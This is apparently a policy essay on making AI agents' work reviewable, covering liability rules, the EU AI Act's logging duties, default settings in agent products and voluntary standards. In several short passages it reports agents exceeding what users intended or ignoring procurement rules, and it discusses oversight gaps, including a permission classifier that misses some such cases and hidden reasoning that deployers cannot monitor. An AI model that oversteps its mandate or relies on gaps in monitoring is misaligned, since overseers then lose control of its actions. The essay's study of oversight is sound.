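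Merchants have a clear reason to want such records, because they usually have to return the money when they lose a dispute over a charge. Suppose a merchant makes 100,000 sales of $80 each to agents, and customers dispute 500 of them, worth $40,000 in total. If signed mandates raise the share of disputes the merchant wins from 30% to 70%, the merchant saves $16,000, or 16 cents per sale, which is far more than it costs to produce and check a signature with software.

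A mandate may help the customer less than the merchant. Suppose a customer's mandate authorises an agent to spend up to $150 on running shoes, and the agent buys a pair unsuitable for the race the customer described. The mandate proves that the purchase was within its limits, which helps the merchant keep the money. Someone would have to read the agent's trace to find out whether it ignored the customer's description.

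AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence that helps them establish liability, but the networks still have to decide which party bears the loss when a mandate is missing, invalid or too vague.

### What happened when chip cards changed who paid

The US move to chip cards shows what such a decision can achieve. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief can copy it onto a counterfeit card, whereas a chip produces a new code each time. But shops had little reason to buy chip readers, because the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit.

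In October 2015 the big card networks changed their rules so that the shop's side of the transaction would generally bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips. No law required shops to upgrade. A shop that expected to lose $1,000 a year to counterfeits would recover the cost of a $500 terminal in six months, while a café that expected to lose $20 a year could sensibly keep its old one.

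By 2019, Visa was reporting that counterfeit fraud, the kind the change targeted, had fallen by more than three-quarters at US shops with chip terminals. Those shops chose to upgrade, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the liability rule, but the rule gave them a strong reason to upgrade.

The switch to chip cards was slow and expensive for some merchants. The card networks postponed the change for fuel pumps from 2017 to 2021. Some shops sued because they had bought chip terminals but still had to pay for fraud while they waited for certification. Criminals moved towards online purchases, where the chip offers no protection.

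Card networks could write a similar rule for agents. When a customer disputes an agent's purchase, the merchant would pay if it accepted the order without a valid mandate, and the agent vendor would pay if the agent broke the limits of a valid one. Each would then have a reason to keep the record that protects it, even if no customer asked to see it.

Such a rule would probably work best for simple questions, such as whether a terminal read the chip, whether a signature is valid or whether a purchase stayed within a spending limit. Software can't check whether an agent chose the shoes the customer had in mind. If networks made only the simple failures expensive, vendors might produce perfect mandates and spend little on improving the agent's judgement.

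### Records can help the other side

A company that keeps a full record of its agents' mistakes may be creating evidence against itself, because each side in a US lawsuit can generally demand relevant records from the other. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the records it has, but it usually has no duty to create them in the first place. Before a lawsuit is expected, its lawyers might therefore advise it to record less or delete old traces sooner.

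Internal reviews can create evidence against the company. If it asks its in-house lawyer why an agent keeps approving bad invoices, the answer might be the most useful document in a later case. Reed Smith points out that many EU countries don't protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure, so the new directive may give claimants access to them.

US environmental law has dealt for decades with the risk that a company's own records will be used against it. A company that audits its own factory may find violations that no inspector knows about, and a written report of them could lead to fines or lawsuits. Oregon passed a law in 1993 that kept such audit reports out of many legal proceedings, and roughly half the states eventually adopted some form of audit privilege or protection from penalties. The privilege generally doesn't cover records that the law already requires a company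 to keep.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed this secrecy and offered lower penalties instead. Under its 1995 policy, revised in 2000, a company can avoid the punitive part of a civil fine if it finds a violation through an audit or a similar system, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. If the company finds the violation another way, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

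The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. If a vendor skipped a legally required $20 review on 10,000 tasks, a regulator with a similar policy could waive the punitive fine but still collect the $200,000 the vendor saved. The vendor would have a reason to confess but couldn't keep the advantage it had gained over more careful rivals.

The results were mixed. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that the state laws had led companies to audit more. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies reported under the EPA's policy tended to be minor and often concerned paperwork. Companies may have left serious violations unreported, or their audits may have been better at finding missing forms than illegal pollution.

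Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reached a more favourable conclusion in 2011, finding that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But better-run facilities may be more likely to report themselves, so the policy may not explain all of the improvement.

Lower penalties would make little difference for most of the agent errors described so far, because approving a bad invoice may break a contract without breaking any law that carries a fine. A legal privilege would also cover private lawsuits, but a broad one would hide evidence from the customer who lost money. Lawmakers could protect a company's analysis of why its agent failed while leaving the original trace open to disclosure. The customer could then find out what the agent did, and the company could investigate the cause without giving the other side an analysis to use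 against it.

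## Do legal mandates produce useful records?

A company may choose not to create records that it fears could be used against it. Lawmakers can remove that choice by requiring the records. Existing mandates seem fairly good at making companies keep records, but do much less to make anyone read them.

The broadest mandate is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose requirements mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

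### What the EU will require of high-risk agents

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system may be creating a risk and help the vendor and deployer monitor how it works in practice.

The Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the detail only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose. One vendor might record only that its agent opened a document, while another might also record each document's name and date, which a reviewer of the $45,000 invoice would have needed.

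*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. In the invoice case, a perfect list of tool calls wouldn't show whether the clerk thought following up the two flags was the agent's job.

*Article 19* (activeMind.legal's text) requires the vendor, which the Act calls the provider, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. *Article 26* (the European Commission's text) puts the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but six months is a short minimum for mistakes that surface at a yearly audit. If an agent makes errors evenly through the year and the audit takes place at the end, a deployer that keeps only the minimum will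 have deleted the logs for half of those errors.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under *Article 14*, vendors must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system.

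Neither article sets a share of tasks that someone must review. The exception is again remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though some police and border uses may be exempt. The Act sets a minimum for producing and keeping evidence but mostly lets the deployer choose the share of tasks that anyone reads, which is *s* in the earlier cost formula.

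Companies may also mistake naming an overseer for actual oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It would want to see who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### Which agents the Act covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them, so an agent is high-risk only if its intended use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The list includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk rules normally cover an agent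 that ranks job applicants, but not one that only matches invoices, writes ordinary software or answers customers' emails. While preparing the law, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its vendor intends, and the law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it that way. This creates a problem for agents that can do almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its vendor presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells call this a very significant expansion that could bring general-purpose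 chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules.

The guidelines aren't binding, and a vendor can avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. If an employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the employer takes on the vendor's duties but may have no way to add proper logging to another company's product.

The effect of a legal mandate can depend heavily on who decides whether it applies. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or weren't covered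 by it. EU vendors will also classify their own systems, although national authorities can challenge the result.

### What the duties cost, and what delay saves

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards were late, many countries hadn't set up authorities to enforce the rules, and legislators feared that going ahead would raise costs.

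A high-risk agent put on the market before the new date is also exempt from the duties until the vendor significantly changes its design. Agents for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and put off major improvements. It may not last long in practice, since vendors often replace the models behind their agents, but it is unclear which replacements would count as a significant change.

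A study for the European Commission estimated the cost of the duties in 2021. DataGuidance reports the total as about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. The study divided the total as follows:

| Duty | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
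| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

These figures are a poor guide to the cost of reviewing agents' work, because the study estimated costs per product rather than per task. At €50 an hour, €7,764 pays for about 155 hours of a reviewer's time, enough to check about 1,900 tasks at five minutes each. If an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, the reviewer would check less than 2% of them.

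At a compliance cost of €30,000 a year, the 16-month delay saves the vendor of an average product about €40,000 if it does nothing until the new deadline. A vendor that prepared for the original deadline saves little and may now face rivals that haven't spent the money.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of changes to digital law, not just the delay. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, criticises the package for lacking a full assessment of its effects and calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. An estimate of what companies save also leaves out what their customers and outsiders lose when errors go unrecorded.

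### Stockbrokers, employers and government departments

The SEC already requires US stockbrokers to keep business communications for at least three years and many trading records for six. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that logs each change, including who made it and when.

Regulators enforce record-keeping rules. Since December 2021 the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose staff discussed business in text messages and apps that the firms didn't archive. The SEC didn't have to prove that any client had lost money, because failing to keep the messages was itself the violation. That makes a record-keeping rule much easier to enforce than a rule against bad advice.

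In June 2024, FINRA, which oversees brokers, reminded firms that their existing duties also apply when they use AI. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it warned that agents may act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decide where a person should step in, but it created no new duty. If an agent emails a client about an investment, the broker clearly has to keep the email, but it is less clear whether the broker also has to keep the reasoning that led to it.

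Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They must keep the data that went into a decision as well as the result, so the record should still exist if a rejected applicant complains two years later. The rules cover decisions such as hiring and promotion but not an agent's other work.

Canada's federal government sets stricter requirements for its departments when they automate riskier decisions, but the rules don't bind private companies. Donaldson describes the scheme in *What affordable oversight looks like*, written for Boost, a New Zealand firm that advises public bodies. Before a department automates a decision, it answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about how it will reduce that risk. The answers place the system at one of four levels. Documentation, peer review and human involvement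 increase with the level, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must repeat the assessment when a system's scope or behaviour changes, and record cases in which staff override the system.

Singapore applied similar thinking to agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access, require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and check whether the human oversight works. The framework is voluntary, so it does little to stop a cheaper rival from skipping these steps.

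Donaldson would go further and grade each class of decision instead of the whole system. Suppose an agency's agent handles 10,000 benefit cases a month, of which 500 would cut off someone's money and the rest are simple renewals. If the riskiest cases set the standard for all, the agency has to review every case, which costs $200,000 at $20 each. Reviewing all 500 risky cases and a random 1% of the others costs $11,900. This approach depends on sorting the cases correctly, and a careless agency might classify too many as simple. Sampling also does little for someone whose renewal goes wrong and isn't reviewed, so Donaldson argues that appeals should be easy.

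Appeals are also a cheap way to choose what to review, because the person affected often knows something that isn't in the log. Records can be more useful when the people they concern can demand a review. Donaldson's example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised around 470,000 unlawful debts against people who had received benefits and made them hard to challenge. The government eventually repaid AU$751 million.

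### What electronic logs did to trucking

The US trucking industry provides unusually good evidence of what a record-keeping mandate can and can't achieve. To prevent fatigue, federal rules generally let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours, within a 14-hour window, before taking ten hours off. For decades drivers wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017 most had to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Inspectors began ordering drivers without one off the road in April 2018. The regulator had predicted that the devices would save 26 lives a year.

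Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the results in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, using records of roadside inspections and crashes. Most large carriers had already installed electronic logs, so the mandate changed little for them, while small carriers had mostly kept paper logs. This let the researchers compare the two groups before and after the deadline, which helps separate the mandate's effect from anything that affected the whole industry, such as a busy year for freight.

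The mandate worked as a record-keeping rule. Violations of the hours limits fell by roughly half, most of all at small carriers. But accidents at small carriers didn't fall relative to those at large ones, and speeding and other unsafe driving increased.

The likely explanation is that drivers tried to cover the same distance in less time. A 690-mile trip takes 11.5 hours at an average of 60 miles an hour. With a paper log, a driver could write down 11 hours. To actually finish within 11 hours, the driver has to average almost 63. Many large carriers fit devices that limit a truck's speed, so their drivers are less able to make up time by driving faster.

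The study covers only the first months of strict enforcement, and serious accidents are rare enough that a small benefit would be hard to detect. Drivers may well have had fewer crashes from fatigue but more from speeding. Still, the mandate clearly improved compliance with limits on driving hours without achieving its purpose of improving safety.

Rules for agents could fail in the same way. If a law requires a log of every action, companies will probably produce one. If it requires a person to approve every payment, the records will contain an approval for every payment. But a clerk who had to approve 480 payments in an eight-hour day would have only one minute for each, and would spend less after falling behind. At the company that doubled its output, silent approvals nearly tripled even without a legal mandate.

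A regulator could instead measure whether reviewers catch errors. Some airport X-ray machines insert false images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A company could similarly plant false invoices among real ones. If reviewers caught about half of 200 planted errors, the measured catch rate would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, precise enough to identify a reviewer who reads almost nothing. Companies might train reviewers to recognise the planted errors, so someone outside the company should choose the errors and change them often.

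### The case for requiring records

A mandate makes a firm's rivals pay for review as well. In the earlier example with four firms, review cost a firm 64% of its profit if it alone paid, but 19% if all four had to pay. Voluntary agreements can spread the cost too, but a firm can usually leave one when it becomes expensive.

Mandates can also protect people outside the deal who can't bargain for better records, such as the consultancies that lose work when an agent ignores the three-quote rule.

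A company can't go back and record what it didn't capture at the time. Under the EU's product liability rules, a court can't order a vendor to disclose evidence it never had, and a logging duty would help fill that gap.

These arguments for a mandate are strongest where agents' errors hurt outsiders and a log would reveal the errors. They are weaker when a company uses agents for its own internal reports, because the company bears most of the loss from errors.

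### What can go wrong

Critics often expect mandates to produce paperwork, and the organisational charts that IAPP describes lend them some support. A company can satisfy a vague duty with a document that nobody uses. Lawmakers can reduce this by requiring evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as the results of tests with planted errors or a log that matches the bank's list of payments. These checks cost more, and a regulator without the staff to run them will probably go back to collecting documents.

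A second worry is that the fixed cost of compliance protects large companies, as it may have done under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The EU has tried to reduce this effect with a 2026 amendment that lets all small and medium-sized vendors use a simplified quality management system, previously available only to the very smallest. Simplifying the paperwork for small firms makes more sense than exempting them from review, which would let them undercut firms that pay for it. Delaying or loosening the rules may not help small firms either. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that looser rules could further entrench foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate.

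Rules can also become outdated as technology changes. In 1997 the SEC let brokers store records electronically, but only in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, which suited the optical discs of the time. It didn't accept an ordinary database with a full history of changes until 2022. A law that listed exactly what agents must log today could become outdated even faster. Article 12 avoids this by describing what the logs should make possible. But companies then need standards to know what that means in practice, and the lack of those standards was one of the reasons for the delay. A legislature could put the duty in the law and the technical details in a standard that experts revise every year or two.

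The last common objection is that work will move to countries with looser rules. The AI Act addresses some of this. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers vendors that sell in the EU wherever they are based, and foreign deployers if the output of their AI is used in the EU. A recruitment firm can't avoid the Act by running its agent in another country and sending the ranked list of applicants to Berlin. But the Act may be hard to enforce against a small foreign firm, and it doesn't protect a European firm that competes for customers in Brazil against rivals with no such duties. The size of that disadvantage depends on how much compliance costs. Logging at a fraction of a cent per task is unlikely to drive anyone abroad, but a $20 review of every task might.

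### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" as another answer to fast-changing technology. The government sets the result it wants and licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to hire one. For payment agents, the target might be that reviewers catch 80% of planted errors. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check this, and the government could revoke the licence of one that failed.

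If companies can choose among competing regulators, they may choose the most lenient one, so a lot depends on how the government pays and supervises the regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this with a model of companies racing to develop a new AI capability. In the model, an unsafe company works faster and usually wins, but risks a disaster.

The model shows why a regulator may be needed. Suppose skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that other costs hardly matter. In the model, the companies would then be better off as a group working safely if the risk of disaster is above 33%, but without regulation they tend to settle on working safely only if it is above 78%. Between those figures, they tend to skip safety even though this leaves them all worse off. The calculation counts only the companies' own gains and losses,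 so the risk at which outsiders would want them to slow down is probably much lower.

In a model by Bova and his colleagues, each regulator decides whether to spend money on good tools for detecting unsafe work, and companies see that decision before choosing how safely to work. They find that paying the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches undermines itself. If a regulator has good tools, the companies start to behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops paying for the tools, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

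Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator except those it finds missed unsafe work they should have caught. As a rough illustration, suppose good tools cost a regulator an extra $100,000 per company, the government pays $300,000, and companies work safely only when their regulator has good tools.

| How the government pays | Regulator with good tools | Regulator without them |
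|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | Loses $100,000 | Earns nothing |
| Standing payment; government finds half of the missed cases | Earns $200,000 | Earns $150,000 |
| Standing payment; government finds a quarter of them | Earns $200,000 | Earns $225,000 |

The standing payment works here only if the government finds more than a third of the cases that its regulators miss. Bova and his colleagues also stress that the government itself has to keep monitoring the market. A larger payment would help by giving regulators more to lose, but in the model, generous payments can lead to too much regulation when the risks are low.

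Companies in the model also know how good their regulator is. If they couldn't tell, a regulator with good tools would catch some unsafe companies, and bounties might work better. The model doesn't cover bribery, or a regulator that is lenient with a company to keep it as a client. To catch either problem, the government would have to recheck some of the regulators' work, using logs that neither the company nor its regulator could change.

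## Who sets the defaults, and could they make reviewability normal?

The vendor sets the default, which determines what an agent records if the customer changes nothing. A vendor can change the default for every customer at once, without waiting for a law, but customers can usually change it back.

### Why people keep defaults, and when they don't

Psychologists give three reasons why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort. People may read it as advice from whoever designed the choice. They may also treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

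Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared uptake of an option when it was the default with uptake when people had to choose it. Defaults raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average rise was about 27 percentage points. If 40% of deployers would switch on full traces themselves, making full traces the default would raise the share to about 67%, assuming an effect of the same size.

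Effects varied widely around the average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a clear negative effect in two. If true effects follow a bell curve, these results imply that roughly one default in eight does nothing or backfires.

Two raters scored how much each study's design relied on each of the three reasons. Defaults worked better when they seemed like advice or like the status quo, but the effort of switching made no measurable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the result on effort, because few of the studies varied it. Governments sometimes change how much effort opting out takes. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then began to require a notarised statement.

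Requiring people to choose may work as well as setting a default. In an organ donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to choose. A vendor could likewise require each new deployer to choose how long to keep traces. The same paper notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent default effects.

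Organ donation and retirement saving are choices that people make rarely and then forget, but a default that costs money on every task is harder to forget. Suppose a manager needs half an hour, worth $50, to change a setting. In the earlier example, a $20 review saved the firm $15 in expected losses, so switching it off gains the firm $5 per task and covers the manager's time after ten tasks. If a trace costs the firm a tenth of a cent more than it saves, switching it off covers that time only after 50,000 tasks, and the manager may never look at the setting. Defaults that require recording therefore seem much more likely to survive than defaults that require reading or waiting.

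### When Microsoft charged extra for the log

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. They had obtained a signing key, which they used to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and over 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official inquiry by government and industry experts.

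The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule, called Big Yellow Taxi, that looked for anomalies in a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium service, which the department had bought. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

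Microsoft then found the other 21 organisations. The State Department had paid for the log and for the people who read it, and its alert helped every other victim, including any that had paid for neither. An organisation deciding whether to buy the premium service had little reason to count the benefit to others.

Microsoft also lacked logs that might have shown how or when the hackers got the key, and the company still hadn't found out by the time the board finished its review.

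In July 2023, Microsoft promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get the mailbox log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also raised their default retention period from 90 days to 180. In February 2024, CISA, the US cyber defence agency, announced that Microsoft would switch the logs on automatically for federal agencies, whatever their licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted the whole industry to follow, and wrote that the practice of charging extra for detailed logs "should stop."

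The intrusion probably wasn't the only cause. Over several years, CISA had identified critical logs that cost extra, and it had worked with Microsoft on the problem for about a year. The federal government is also a very large customer, and a small business that wanted the same logs would have had little influence.

Before the change, customers who wanted the detailed logs paid for them. Afterwards, Microsoft bore the direct cost of supplying them to everyone, and customers had one less reason to upgrade. Microsoft could recover some of the money through ordinary subscription prices, but no published figures show whether it did. It continued to sell longer retention and better analysis tools.

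Customers still have to pay to analyse the logs. The board expected many to need more tools for this, and CISA wrote a playbook to help agencies use the logs. A customer that has the free mailbox log but nobody to write a rule like the State Department's might not find out about a break-in until somebody else reported it.

### How encryption became normal on the web

HTTPS encrypts web pages as they are sent, which stops others on the network from reading or altering them. Its share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

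Encryption takes almost no extra computing. The obstacle was the certificate, a signed file that shows a browser it has reached the right site. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate in 2015. Administrators often needed over an hour to install one and had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study found certificates configured correctly on only 45% of servers.

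Let's Encrypt, a service run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, began giving certificates to the public in December 2015. Its software checks that the applicant controls the site, then issues the certificate, with no manual work on either side. The founders made certificates expire after 90 days, partly to encourage operators to automate renewal, since few would want to do it by hand every quarter.

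Browsers then made missing encryption visible. In 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", a change Google had announced nearly two years earlier (*A milestone for Chrome security*). In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting that asks for permission before opening an unencrypted site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on 21 October, in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, that the setting was now on by default for all users.

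Chrome could be strict despite competition from other browsers because most sites had already adopted encryption. If it had asked permission before loading every unencrypted page in 2015, it would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and many users would probably have switched browsers. By the time Google tested the new default, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

The effect of free certificates is hard to separate from that of the labels, but the pages that remain unencrypted suggest that both mattered. The largest group is on private networks, such as company intranets, where a trusted certificate is still complicated to get. On Linux computers, 84% of all page loads use HTTPS, compared with nearly 97% of those from public sites. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of the public sites that haven't switched, switching isn't especially hard but "simply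 has not received attention", a problem that a warning can help with.

Sponsors paid for much of the change. The Internet Security Research Group's *10 years* (2025) lists the first five as Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust. In the first ten months of 2025, the group got 40% of its income from sponsorships, 24% from grants and 23% from contributions, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Some sponsors sell internet services and benefit when people trust the web, so their support may not be pure charity. Site operators spent time switching, and Google paid for the changes to Chrome.

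Let's Encrypt (2025) expected its service to cost about $4.5 million that year, or about 0.6 cents for each of the 762 million websites it was serving. The free service made encryption cheap for operators who would accept a basic certificate, but it did not force the five largest certificate sellers to cut their list prices, which were at least as high in 2019 as in 2015.

Like encryption, recording what an agent does is awkward to set up but costs little per task. Having a person read the record is expensive for each task. Encryption protects a web page only in transit, and a fraudster's site can have a valid certificate. Similarly, an agent's work could be labeled as having a full trace and still contain a mistake that the trace records but nobody has noticed.

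### What agent products do when nobody changes the settings

Coding agents show how readily people give up a default that interrupts them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked for permission before it edited a file or ran most commands. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also found that new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, and the most experienced users ran over 40% that way.

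Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving some of its actions, which may be a better use of attention than repeatedly clicking "yes". But someone who leaves the agent running overnight neither watches it nor approves its actions.

In March 2026 Anthropic added a middle option in which a classifier handles approvals. In its tests the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A careful person should miss fewer of these cases, but the classifier may still do better than a tired person, though Anthropic didn't publish a direct comparison.

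OpenAI's Codex relied more on limits. By default, it could edit files and run commands inside the project's folder without asking, but it needed approval to work outside the folder or use the internet. This saves the user's attention for the actions most likely to cause harm outside the folder, but it doesn't catch a wrong calculation inside it.

By default, Claude Code deleted the session records on a user's computer after 30 days, and OpenAI's programming interface stored an agent's responses for 30 days. Microsoft's standard email customers, by comparison, get 180 days of records. Deployers could save their agents' records elsewhere, but one that kept the 30-day defaults would have lost the records of about eleven-twelfths of the year's work by the time of an annual audit.

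Customers of both companies generally saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, although they paid for all the reasoning tokens. The developers have reason to hide the full text, since a competitor could use it to train a rival model. But a deployer that doesn't receive the full reasoning can't run its own monitor on it, so it has to rely on the developer's monitoring or on other evidence, such as tool calls and test results.

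Both companies also reserved central audit records for customers on their enterprise plans, much as Microsoft once did with its mailbox log. A small bookkeeping firm on a cheaper plan would have had to collect records from each employee's account or computer. Vendors can point out that large customers ask for such features and can pay for them, but that was also true of the mailbox log before 2023.

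### A shared format for traces

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a common trace format that would record which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it opened. They argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, not on risk.

The leading candidate for a default comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides standard ways to record what software does. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts the project. Engineers from competing companies do much of the work, so their employers pay most of the cost. In return, those companies avoid building a separate connection to every other company's product. A vendor also gains little by keeping its own names for ordinary events.

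OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool that an agent called. In early 2026 the project still classed the conventions as in development, so a company that adopted them might have to change its software later.

The conventions leave out the content of prompts, answers and tool calls unless someone chooses to record it. That protects private data and keeps traces small, but it can omit what a reviewer needs. In the $45,000 invoice case, a default trace might leave out the name and date of the payment procedure. Claude Code could export records through OpenTelemetry if the deployer turned this on, but the records left out the text of users' prompts unless the deployer also chose to include it.

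A better default might record each document's name and version, with a fingerprint of its contents, and leave the full text in the company's files. A reviewer could then find the outdated procedure without the trace holding a second copy of anyone's bank details.

### Could competitors agree on a floor?

Whether a voluntary minimum standard would last depends on how much one firm could gain by leaving. The table uses the earlier example of four equal firms. The first column shows the cost after subtracting what the firm itself saves through fewer errors.

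| Net cost of the standard per task | Yearly profit if all four comply | Yearly profit of a firm that leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,296,000 | $2,704,000 | 109% |
| $5 | $1,521,000 | $1,849,000 | 22% |
| $0.10 | $1,598,400 | $1,604,800 | 0.4% |

Voluntary agreements look much more promising for records than for human review. If firms agreed to pay for a $20 review that saves them nothing, one of them could double its profit by dropping out. A firm that dropped a ten-cent trace would gain almost nothing and might lose a customer who cared about having it.

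The largest voluntary agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

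These commitments concern how a few large companies control their own operations. They don't require a bookkeeping firm to keep its agents' traces or have anyone read them. Nothing announced so far obliges the auditors to ask what each company's products record by default, but asking could affect everyday work, since a change to one popular product would reach many deployers.

Competitors also have to consider antitrust law when they make any agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam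 Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Vendors would take less antitrust risk by agreeing on a shared trace format than by agreeing on a fee for review or a cap on how many tasks their agents may do. US courts treat agreements among competitors on prices or output as illegal in themselves, but usually judge technical standards by their effects. A 2004 law also limits the damages that standards organisations can face, though it doesn't give their member companies the same protection. An expensive requirement that kept small rivals out of the market could also create legal risk, even if it were called a safety standard.

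Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. For record-keeping, guidance might be enough. Regulators could specify which subjects competitors may discuss and ask them to develop the standard in an open process that includes small vendors and customers. An exemption would remove more legal risk but could protect an agreement that raised prices without improving review.

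### Firms that stay outside

An agreement among the largest vendors would not bind a company that builds its own agent on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a company can run them on its own computers with no logging and without any vendor knowing.

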